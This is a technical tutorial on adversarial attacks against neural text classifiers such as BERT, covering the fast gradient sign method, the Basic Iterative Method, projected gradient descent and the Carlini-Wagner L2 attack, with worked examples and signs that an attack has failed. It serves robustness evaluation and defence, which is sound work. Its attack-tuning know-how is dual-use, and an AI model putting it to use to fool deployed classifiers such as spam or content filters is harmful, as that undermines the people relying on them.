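# Adversarial Examples for Neural Text Classifiers: the Carlini-Wagner L2 Attack, the Basic Iterative Method, and What They Teach Defenders

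## How a text classifier can be fooled by a small change

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail, or favourable or unfavourable reviews. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gives it the wrong label, while a person would still give it the original one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates some early cases to 2004, when two groups demonstrated adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two other groups independently found an effective way to search for adversarial examples using the classifier's gradients. One of those groups, led by Christian Szegedy and working on images, coined the name.

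Most of the methods that followed also came from work on images, where an attacker can change a pixel's brightness too slightly for a viewer to notice. Words cannot be changed this finely. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) prints several rewrites of a news item headed "Congress Passes Bill Allowing Space Tours", which automatic attacks produced against a topic classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model. An attack named GAversary changed "Congress" to "Senate" and the "final" frontier to the "ultimate" one. Another, A2T, moved the vote from Wednesday to Thursday. A third, BAE, replaced the headline's verb and left "Congress senate Bill". A reader would probably assign all of these to the same topic, though one has the wrong date and another is ungrammatical. A slight change is therefore harder to define for text than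 for images. Gradient attacks avoid this problem by measuring change in the numbers that represent the words.

### From a sentence to a label

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, a draft textbook chapter, describe how BERT and its relatives produce those numbers. A tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 of them in the original English BERT). The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in BERT). It adds information about each token's position and passes the lists through 12 layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list, taking the other tokens' lists into account, so "good" after "not" gets different numbers from "good" on its own. BERT also puts a special token at the front of the text, and that token's final list tends to carry information about the whole sequence.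 A small last layer, trained for the specific task, multiplies this list by a set of weights to give one score, called a logit, for each class.

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Training needs a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

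A much simpler classifier shows how changing one word can reverse a decision. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) works through a film review represented by six features, one of which is the number of words that appear on a list of positive terms. The review contains three such words, and each adds 2.5 to the logit. The logit is 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is favourable. If the reviewer had replaced "great" with a synonym missing from the list, the logit would fall to −1.667 and the probability to 0.16. The classifier would then label the review unfavourable, although its opinion of the film had not changed.

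Some of a neural classifier's weak points begin with the tokenizer. A single mistyped letter can break a common word into several rare pieces, each with its own embedding, so a tiny edit to the text may cause a large change inside the model. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) lists this interaction between perturbations and tokenization among the things that complicate robustness in text, along with the discreteness of language and the need to preserve meaning.

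### The gradient as a direction

During training, a computer works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and then adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and does the same calculation for the embeddings. The result is the gradient g, which has one number for every entry of the embedding: the rate at which the loss rises as that entry increases. If the attacker adds a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by roughly

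g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Among all perturbations of the same straight-line length, the one that points in the direction of the gradient g makes this sum largest, so a small change in that direction raises the error most.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied the idea to text. They joined the embeddings of a whole document into one long vector and moved it a distance ε along the gradient g of the loss, which gives δ = ε g/‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's length. (Their formula has a minus sign because they take the gradient of the log-probability, which falls as the loss rises.) They also warn against the common misconception that training on such perturbations is the same as training on noise. In a space with many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient. For a single BERT embedding,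 which has 768 dimensions, the part of a random step that lies along the gradient is typically about 1/√768, or 1/28, of the step's length. To a first approximation, random noise therefore shifts the loss only about 1/28 as far as a deliberate step of the same size, and it lowers the loss as often as it raises it, so a classifier that handles noise well may still fail against a small change chosen deliberately.

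All of this holds only close to the starting point, because a neural network's gradient changes as the embedding moves. The Basic Iterative Method therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, and an attack by someone who can read them is called a white-box attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) assumes this access throughout its work on image classifiers. The paper calls the assumption conservative and realistic because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, then use adversarial examples that fool the substitute against the original. Vassilev and colleagues instead justify studying white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst case.

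An attack that perturbs word embeddings assumes access that a real attacker may not have. Someone who submits a review to a website can choose its words but cannot submit an embedding. Miyato and colleagues noted that the perturbed embeddings in their own method do not map to any word, and that an adversary presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. They therefore proposed the method as a way to train better classifiers and said it was not meant as a defence.

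Attacks also differ in whether they aim for one particular wrong class (targeted) or any wrong class (untargeted). *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that this distinction disappears when there are only two classes. When there are more, an untargeted attack takes less computation than running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the closest result, but it is often less accurate, according to Carlini and Wagner.

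The most convenient measure of an untargeted attack's progress is the margin, which is the logit of the original class minus the highest logit of any other class. The label changes when the margin falls below zero. An attacker can therefore minimise the margin directly instead of maximising the cross-entropy loss, and *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) gives the margin as its example of a loss for attackers to optimise.

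### An example with two numbers

Take an invented classifier small enough to work out by hand. It labels film reviews positive or negative, its embeddings have only two entries, and the review is "good film". The attacker may alter only the embedding of "good", which is e = (1.0, 0.5). The margin for "positive" is

m = 2e₁ + e₂ − 1.5

which comes to 2.0 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.0. With two classes the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + exp(−m)), here 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. The gradient of the loss is about (−0.54, −0.27), so the quickest way to raise the error is to lower both entries, the first twice as fast as the second. The vocabulary offers two other words for the same place in the sentence.

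| Word | Embedding | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.0 | positive |
| fine | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.4 | positive |
| passable | (0.1, 0.1) | −1.2 | negative |

How far the embedding of "good" has to move before the margin reaches zero depends on how we measure distance. Attackers mostly use one of three norms. The L0 norm counts the entries that change. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, √(δ₁² + δ₂²). The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any entry.

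The shortest L2 path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, in the direction (−2, −1). Each unit of length along this path lowers the margin by √(2² + 1²) = √5, so a margin of 1.0 takes a step of 1/√5 = 0.447, which ends at (0.6, 0.3). L∞ distance counts only the largest change to any entry, so if one entry moves by t, the other can also move by t without increasing the distance. Lowering both by t reduces the margin by 2t + t = 3t. The boundary is therefore 1/3 = 0.333 away, at roughly (0.667, 0.167). Both results follow from a formula for linear classifiers in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which divides the margin by the straight-line length of the weights for an L2 distance and by the sum of their absolute values for an L∞ distance. An attacker minimizing L0 would lower only the first entry, by 0.5.

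| Change to "good" | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.4, −0.2) | 2 | **0.447** | 0.400 |
| (−0.333, −0.333) | 2 | 0.471 | **0.333** |
| (−0.5, 0) | **1** | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Every row of the table reaches the same boundary, and each is the smallest change by one measure and by no other. (At the boundary itself the two classes tie, so a real attack has to go slightly further; DeepFool lengthens its final perturbation by 2 per cent to get across.)

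Mathematics alone does not determine which norm is right. Carlini and Wagner treat the norms as reasonable but imperfect approximations of what the eye notices in images. The norms are harder to justify for text. In *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) observe that two edits with the same L0 distance can have very different effects, one leaving a word nearly unchanged and the other reversing its meaning. Attacks that swap tokens usually allow only replacements with similar embeddings, but *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites several studies in which such replacements still did not preserve the meaning.

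### Two problems to solve

An attacker would like a wrong label that the classifier gives with high confidence, and would also like to change very little. The two wishes conflict, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of gradient attacks on image classifiers, sort attacks by which of them comes first. Some fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change they may make, and look for the greatest error within it:

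maximise L(e + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss and y the original label. Others insist on the wrong label and look for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(e + δ) ≠ y

The Basic Iterative Method belongs to the family with a fixed budget, and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack searches for the smallest change.

In the example, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 causes the greatest error by lowering both entries by the full 0.5, which brings the margin to −0.5, although a change of 0.333 would have reached the boundary. A search for the smallest change instead stops as soon as the label flips, where the classifier is almost undecided. The effect of a budget also depends on its norm. An ε of 0.4 lowers the margin by 1.2 in L∞, which changes the label, but by only 0.894 in L2, which leaves a margin of 0.106 and the label unchanged.

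Minimum-change attacks yield more information for each input than attacks with a fixed budget. If the smallest successful change has size d, an attack with budget ε succeeds when ε is larger than d and fails when it is smaller, so one set of distances gives the classifier's accuracy at every budget. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* lists this among the advantages of such attacks. But it depends on finding the true minimum. The formula from DeepFool does that for a linear classifier, but a neural network's boundary is curved, so attacks on it can only approximate the minimum. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists at the distance it found, though a closer one may exist. A failed attack does not prove that there is no adversarial example, because a better search might have found one. Carlini and Wagner note that attacks give an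 upper bound on a network's robustness, and that this bound may be useless if the attacks are weak.

Text poses a further obstacle because neither (0.6, 0.3) nor (0.667, 0.167) is the embedding of any word. The only available word that changes the label is "passable". Its L2 distance from "good" is 0.985, more than twice the distance from "good" to the boundary, and many readers would not take "passable film" as praise.

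## The Basic Iterative Method: many small steps within a fixed limit

An attacker with an L∞ budget may change every entry of the input by up to ε. The simplest way to spend that budget is to look at the sign of each entry of the gradient and move the entry by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this the fast gradient sign method:

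x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the input (an image, or the embeddings of a text), y is its original label, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function turns every positive number into 1 and every negative number into −1, so an entry with a tiny gradient moves as far as an entry with a large one. The L∞ limit applies to each entry separately, so moving the entries with tiny gradients doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

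Goodfellow and colleagues used the method to support an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n entries and the weights have an average absolute size w, a sign step changes the score by εwn. For a fixed budget ε and average weight size w, this change grows in proportion to n, so tiny changes to many entries can add up to a large change in the score. In the invented film classifier, the weights 2 and 1 average 1.5 and n is 2, so the margin falls by 3ε. With 768 entries and the same average weight size, it would fall by 1,152ε.

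For a linear classifier, the method finds the most damaging change within the limit. A logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6 per cent error rate got 99 per cent of them wrong when every pixel moved by ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks share this weakness because their designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train. With the same ε, a neural network mislabelled 89.4 per cent of the adversarial digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

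### Repeating the step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, replaced the one large step with many small ones and named the result the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇L(xₙ, y)) )

Each round calculates a new gradient at the current point xₙ and moves every entry by a small amount α. Clip then moves any entry that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. For images, it also keeps each pixel between 0 and 255. The limit is measured from the original input x, not from the previous step, so no entry can change by more than ε in total.

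Carlini and Wagner restate this update loosely, starting from zero and clipping each step instead of the result. Taken literally, their version would leave any step smaller than ε unchanged and would not limit the sum of the steps, so the original formula is the better one to implement.

In the experiments of Kurakin and colleagues, α was one brightness level and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 steps for ε = 16. They chose this rule by rough judgement so that a pixel could reach the limit without too much computation. The rule leaves few spare steps. With ε = 8, a pixel can take one step in the wrong direction, reverse it, and still reach the limit on the tenth step.

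They also described a targeted variant. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, many of them close relatives, and an untargeted attack may do no more than turn one breed of sled dog into another. The least-likely-class method picks the class to which the model gives the lowest probability for the original image and steps towards it:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ − α · sign(∇L(xₙ, y_LL)) )

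The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants a low loss for the chosen class y_LL. A good classifier's least likely class is usually very unlike the true one, so the mistakes become more striking (a dog labelled as an aeroplane, for instance). The variant makes a difference only for tasks with more than two classes, such as sorting news by topic. For a two-class sentiment classifier, the least likely class is the other one, and the signs in the update are the same as in the basic method.

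On the review "good film", with α = 0.1, the basic method goes as follows.

| Step | Embedding of "good" | Largest change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 0.5) | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.4 | −0.2 |

If ε is 0.3, clipping returns every later step to (0.7, 0.2), where the label is still "positive", so the attack fails. If ε is 0.4, the fourth step changes the label. A single step of 0.4 would reach the same point with one gradient computation instead of four, because a linear classifier's gradient has the same signs everywhere.

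### Where one large step goes wrong

Now suppose the attacker can move only one number, and that moving it by δ gives a curved margin:

m(δ) = 1 − 6δ + 8δ²

| δ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 |

With a budget of 0.6, the fast gradient sign method takes the whole step based on the starting slope of −6. The margin ends at 0.28, with the label unchanged, because the curve turns upwards on the way. With a constant slope, it would have ended at −2.6. The Basic Iterative Method, taking steps of 0.1, reaches a margin of −0.08 at δ = 0.3, which changes the label. The next step lowers the margin to −0.12 at δ = 0.4, where the slope is positive, so the attack steps back to 0.3 and then alternates between the two points, well inside its budget. Kurakin and colleagues also saw that iterative attacks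 on images do not always end at the limit.

The single step would have succeeded with a *smaller* budget of 0.4. A larger budget still permits every smaller change, so a perfect attack never does worse when ε increases. In real experiments, a drop in success as the budget grows shows that the search is failing, not that the classifier is robust.

An iterative attack can still overshoot if its steps are too long. With α = 0.6, it alternates between 0 and 0.6 forever. With α = 0.3, it finds an adversarial example on the first step, overshoots to 0.6 on the second, and returns to 0.3 on the third. A program that runs an even number of steps and checks only the last point would report a failure, so it is safer to keep the best point found along the way.

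Some evidence suggests that real networks are not linear in the direction of the attack. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and if Goodfellow and colleagues were right about linearity, an input and its adversarial example should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different ones, and that the network is markedly less linear along the direction of the sign step than along a random direction. The fast gradient sign method often works anyway, because it only has to end up on the wrong side of the boundary, and the gradient at the start is often accurate enough for that.

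### What repetition gained on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested one-step and iterative attacks on Inception v3, an image classifier, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the percentage of images the classifier still labelled correctly. ε is measured in brightness levels out of 255.

| Attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
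|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step away from the true class (fast gradient sign) | 76.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| Many steps away from the true class (basic iterative) | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The first row comes from a separate network with a shorter training run, so it is only roughly comparable with the second. The basic iterative method beats the fast gradient sign method by around ten points, but it is barely better than a single step towards the least likely class. Repeating the step helps far more when the attack targets that class. At ε = 16, accuracy falls from 29.5 per cent with one step to 0.7 per cent with twenty. In the third row, the single step does less damage at ε = 16 than at ε = 8, which is the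 warning sign from the one-dimensional example.

Carlini and Wagner found the same contrast on ImageNet when they looked for the smallest ε at which each method worked. When any wrong label counted as success, the one-step and iterative methods both succeeded on every image, with the same average change. When the target was a randomly chosen class, the one-step method succeeded on 2 per cent of images and the iterative method on 99 per cent.

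The basic iterative method soon stops improving as the limit ε grows. Raising ε from 2 to 16 lowers accuracy by less than six points. Kurakin and colleagues tested photographs with ε up to 128 and found that the method beat the fast gradient sign method below ε = 48 but made no progress above that, while the fast gradient sign method went on to lower accuracy almost to zero. Its advantage at large ε means little, though, because it adds so much noise that people cannot recognise the picture either, and the result no longer counts as an adversarial example.

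Iterative attacks also produce more fragile results. Kurakin and colleagues printed their adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone, and ran the classifier on the photographs. At ε = 16, on randomly chosen images, this restored the correct label for 12.5 per cent of the successful one-step images, 40.4 per cent of the basic iterative ones and 72.2 per cent of those that aimed at the least likely class. They suggest that the extra steps find subtle combinations of pixel values that the camera disturbs. The methods ranked in the same order when they tested images made for one copy of Inception v3 on another copy with a different random start, where 56, 46 and 13 per cent of the successful images also fooled the second network. Adversarial text has to survive a harsher disturbance than a camera causes if the attack must eventually replace its altered embeddings with those of real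 words.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that the basic iterative method is essentially a standard tool of optimisation, projected gradient descent. They write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where Π is projection, which moves a point to the nearest point that respects the budget. For an L∞ budget, projection is the same as clipping each entry. For an L2 budget it shortens a perturbation that has grown too long and keeps its direction. The attacker can thus choose the norm and leave the rest of the scheme alone. (An L2 attack usually replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its length.)

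Their version also starts from a random point within the budget instead of the original input. Following the gradient uphill may lead to a minor peak of the loss, and restarting elsewhere gives the attacker another chance to find a higher one. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better adversarial examples than projected gradient descent does, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

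Restarts can help even when they reach similar losses, because a slightly higher loss can be enough to cross the boundary. The table gives the accuracy of a digit classifier trained to resist this attack, with ε = 0.3 and steps of 0.01.

| | 1 random start | 20 random starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Someone who ran only the cheapest version would have missed more than a third of the errors that the most thorough version found.

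*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), which introduces a method for training language models on perturbed embeddings, reports a smaller check of the same kind for text. Projected gradient descent from 100 random starts on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, converged to almost the same loss each time. But the budget was only 1 per cent of the length of the input's embeddings, and the loss can curve only slightly over so short a distance. The result is therefore weak evidence about budgets large enough to turn one word into another.

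### From pixels to embeddings

Embeddings, unlike pixels, have no fixed range, so the part of the clip that keeps values between 0 and 255 disappears and ε loses its natural unit. Doubling all of a model's embeddings and halving the weights that multiply them would leave its labels unchanged but halve the effect of a perturbation of length ε. Miyato and colleagues noticed that a model could learn embeddings so large that the perturbations no longer mattered. They prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a mean of zero and a variance of one, with each word weighted by its frequency. Zhu and colleagues did not rescale the embeddings, so the same value of ε may mean something quite different in the two papers.

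Most work on embeddings also measures the step in L2. The update in *FreeLB* is

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · g/‖g‖₂ )

where g is the gradient at the current point and the length ‖g‖₂ covers the embeddings of all the tokens, laid end to end. Projection multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever it is longer than ε. For "good film", each step of 0.1 moves the embedding of "good" by about (−0.089, −0.045) and lowers the margin by 0.224. Four steps leave it at 0.106, and the fifth brings it to −0.118.

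Settings do not carry over between sign steps and L2 steps. An L2 step of size α has a straight-line length of α, but a sign step of size α on a 768-entry embedding has a length of α√768, or nearly 28α.

An attacker must also decide whether the budget applies to each token or to the whole text. Zhu and colleagues give the whole sentence one budget, and the attack may use all of it on a single token. Giving each of 100 tokens a budget of that size would allow a total change ten times as long, since √100 = 10. Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, objected that a sentence budget treats words that matter for the task the same as words that do not. Their method divides the length of each token's perturbation by the length of the longest one in the sentence. It then adds the next step and multiplies the sum by that ratio. If a token's perturbation was half as long as the longest one, the method halves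 the updated perturbation, while the token with the longest one keeps its full update. The method then applies a limit to the whole sentence.

The choice affects what a successful attack means. In the invented vocabulary, "passable" lies 0.985 from "good", so a sentence budget of 1.0 allows one replacement of that size. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, the same budget moves each by only 0.1, and no word comes close to becoming another. Zhu and colleagues call their embedding attack strictly stronger than an attack on the text itself, since it can make changes that no choice of words can. That holds only when the budget is large enough to include the word changes too. With a budget of 0.5, an embedding attack can reach points between words, but it cannot change "good" to "passable" as a writer could.

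### How the method fails

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) categorized the ways gradient attacks fail and designed six automatic checks for these failures, which they tested on more than 15 models. Two of the failures they describe were new and affected many popular implementations and published evaluations. Several common failures leave signs that anyone running an attack can look for.

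One problem is stopping too early. Mądry and colleagues attacked an image classifier at ε = 8 with steps of 2, and its accuracy fell from 50.0 per cent after 7 steps to 45.8 per cent after 20. Seven steps of 2 cover a distance of 14, so a pixel that started at one end of its allowed range, which is 16 wide, could not have reached the other. When an attack stops too early, the loss is still rising at the last step, and the success rate climbs if the attacker allows more steps. The attacker can fix this by adding steps until neither changes, but each step takes another forward and backward pass through the network. The competition entry in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) used FreeLB on a small model but dropped it on a larger one because of the extra passes.

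An attack can also fail because its steps are too small to reach the limit. If the number of steps times α is less than ε, the attack does not test the full budget. The best training settings that Zhu and colleagues found for SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, were ε = 0.6 and two steps of 0.1. They note that the perturbation can still reach ε because it starts at a random point. But the random start has a typical length of ε/√3, here about 0.35, and moving in a random direction barely changes the loss. This may do no harm in training, but a robustness test with these settings would report a budget of 0.6 when the gradient had guided at most 0.2 of the movement. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, deliberately enlarged the region their version of FreeLB searched by taking more steps.

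Comparing the length of the final perturbation with ε on the inputs where the attack failed can reveal this problem. A short perturbation alone does not prove it, because the attack on the curved margin also stayed well within its limit, although in that case the loss had stopped rising.

The gradient can also vanish. Multiply all the numbers in the film classifier's margin by 100, so that

m = 200e₁ + 100e₂ − 150

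Every input keeps its label, and the boundary is still 0.333 away from "good" in L∞. But the margin at "good" is now 100, and the probability of "positive", 1/(1 + exp(−100)), is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The loss is then zero, and so is its gradient. The sign of zero is zero, so the embedding stays where it is, and neither a larger ε nor more steps will help. An L2 step would have to divide zero by zero. As long as the gradient isn't zero, the size of either kind of step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so the attack may work normally on one input and do nothing on a slightly more confident one.

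Carlini and Wagner found this in image classifiers protected by defensive distillation, a training method that made the logits roughly 100 times larger. The fast gradient sign method failed because the gradients were almost always zero. Dividing the logits by the same factor before the softmax restores the gradients, but the method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Their own attack avoids the rounding by using the margin, whose gradient in the example is (200, 100). A vanished gradient is easy to detect because the loss stays flat from the first step and, unless the attack began at a random point, the perturbation is exactly zero.

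Vanishing gradients may also explain why the basic iterative method stalled on ImageNet. At ε = 16, the true class was still the classifier's top prediction for 25.9 per cent of images and among its top five for 28.8 per cent. So when the attack failed to push the true class out of the top five, it usually left it in first place. This would happen with images that the classifier labels with near certainty, because the loss for their true class has almost no gradient. The loss for the least likely class is largest on those same images, and the attack that used it succeeded on nearly all of them. Kurakin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

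## The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack: searching for the smallest change

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack looks for the shortest perturbation that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label, whereas the Basic Iterative Method keeps its perturbation within a fixed limit. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines a classifier's robustness at an input as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label, so a good search for that perturbation also measures the classifier's robustness there.

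### From a condition to a penalty

For an input x and a target class t, the problem is

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to label(x + δ) = t

Gradient descent cannot deal with this condition directly. The label jumps at the boundary between two classes and is constant everywhere else, so it has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition with a function f that does have a slope and is at most zero exactly when the classifier assigns the label t. They then add f to the quantity they minimise:

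minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The positive constant c sets how heavily the objective penalizes failure to change the label. If c is small, the best solution is to change almost nothing and leave the label as it was. Changing the label becomes the better solution once c is large enough. For a suitable c, the new problem has the same solution as the original one, but the attacker has to find that c.

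Squaring the length makes the search smoother. The gradient of ‖δ‖₂² is 2δ, which is zero at the start and grows as the perturbation does. The gradient of the unsquared length has size 1 whenever δ is nonzero and is undefined when δ is zero.

Szegedy's group had already used a penalty of this kind in 2013. They minimised the training loss for the target class plus c times the squared distance, and tried different values of c. Carlini and Wagner kept this scheme and tested which function f, value of c and optimiser work best.

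### The margin loss

The function they settled on uses the logits Z:

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The inner maximum is the highest score among the classes other than the target. The difference is positive while that score exceeds the target's and negative once the target's is higher. The number κ (kappa) sets the margin by which the target's score must be higher, and Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 in most of their experiments. With that setting, the outer maximum holds f at zero once the target's score is the highest. f then has no gradient, and the distance term shrinks the perturbation until the input reaches the decision boundary. The cross-entropy loss has no such floor and keeps falling as the target's probability rises, long after the label has changed.

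Carlini and Wagner's paper deals only with targeted attacks. For an untargeted attack, the difference inside f becomes the margin.

### Finding c by hand

In the invented film classifier, changing the embedding of "good" by (δ₁, δ₂) turns the margin of 1.0 into 1 + 2δ₁ + δ₂. With κ = 0 the attack minimises

δ₁² + δ₂² + c · max(1 + 2δ₁ + δ₂, 0)

While the margin is positive, the slope is zero when 2δ₁ + 2c = 0 and 2δ₂ + c = 0. This gives δ = (−c, −c/2) and a margin of 1 − 2.5c.

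| c | δ | Length | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−0.1, −0.05) | 0.112 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | (−0.2, −0.1) | 0.224 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | (−0.3, −0.15) | 0.335 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | (−0.4, −0.2) | 0.447 | 0 |
| more than 0.4 | (−0.4, −0.2) | 0.447 | 0 |

If a tie counts as success, the smallest c that succeeds is 0.4, and this value gives the shortest possible L2 change. The Basic Iterative Method with ε = 0.4 changes both entries by 0.4. That change has an L2 length of 0.566, about 27 per cent longer than the shortest. Much of the difference comes from the method's coarse steps. With the smallest ε that reaches the boundary, its change is only 5 per cent longer than the shortest.

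An attacker can find c by binary search. For example, starting with the range from 0 to 1, the attacker might try 0.5, which succeeds, then 0.25 and 0.375, which both fail, then 0.4375, which succeeds. Each trial requires a complete run of the optimiser and halves the range, so after 20 trials the range is about a millionth wide.

The attack has to repeat the search for each input. For a linear classifier whose margin m has a gradient of length G, the smallest successful c with κ = 0 is 2m/G². In this example, c is 2/5 = 0.4, but a review with a margin of 5 would need c = 2.

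A very large c can make gradient descent overshoot the boundary, even though any c above 0.4 gives the same result in the table. The table shows exact solutions, while gradient descent moves in steps. Suppose c = 10 and each step is 0.05 times the gradient. The first step changes "good" by (−1.0, −0.5), which takes it far past the boundary, to a margin of −1.5. Now only the distance term acts, and each step shortens the perturbation by a tenth. The perturbation has a length of 0.481 just before the label changes back. The next step leaves it too short to cross the boundary, which causes another jump. This does little harm with a linear classifier, because the jump is at least in the right direction. In a neural network, the first jump can end up near a part of the boundary that is far from the original.

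Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. The smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5 per cent of the smallest found with any c on 70 per cent of images, and within 30 per cent on 98 per cent of them.

### Asking for a more confident mistake

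A positive κ makes the attack continue past the boundary until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. For the film review, κ = 0.5 means that the margin must fall to −0.5. Setting 1 − 2.5c = −0.5 gives c = 0.6, so the change is (−0.6, −0.3), with a length of 0.671. This perturbation is 50% longer than the one for κ = 0, and it raises the probability of "negative" from 0.5 to 0.62.

The search for c must then require the full lead κ. A program that accepts any changed label would stop at c = 0.4, and κ would have no effect on the result. The same κ is also a stricter requirement for some classifiers than for others, because their logits differ in scale. Multiplying all the logits by 100, for example, would make a lead of 0.5 negligible.

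A larger lead makes an adversarial example more likely to fool other classifiers. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images, attacked one, and tested the results on the other. The share that fooled the second network rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, reaching nearly 100 per cent. An attacker who can read only a substitute model's weights therefore has a reason to accept a larger perturbation. A larger lead may also help an adversarial example survive later changes, such as replacing altered embeddings with those of real words.

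### Seven loss functions

Carlini and Wagner compared the logit margin with six other functions on 1,000 random instances, using 20 search steps for c and 10,000 optimiser steps for each value of c. The table gives their MNIST results for a random wrong target class, and the success rate for the wrong class that was hardest to reach. The functions ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

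| Function | Success, random target | Mean distance | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% |
| Margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% |
| The same, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 | 17% |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% |
| Margin between logits | 100% | **3.47** | 100% |
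| The same, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 | 100% |

The distances cover only successful attacks, so the probability margin's 3.22 leaves out the harder half of the instances and does not show that the function works well. Among the functions that always succeeded, the logit margin gave the smallest changes and cross-entropy the largest, by 25 per cent. Earlier work had recommended cross-entropy more than any other function.

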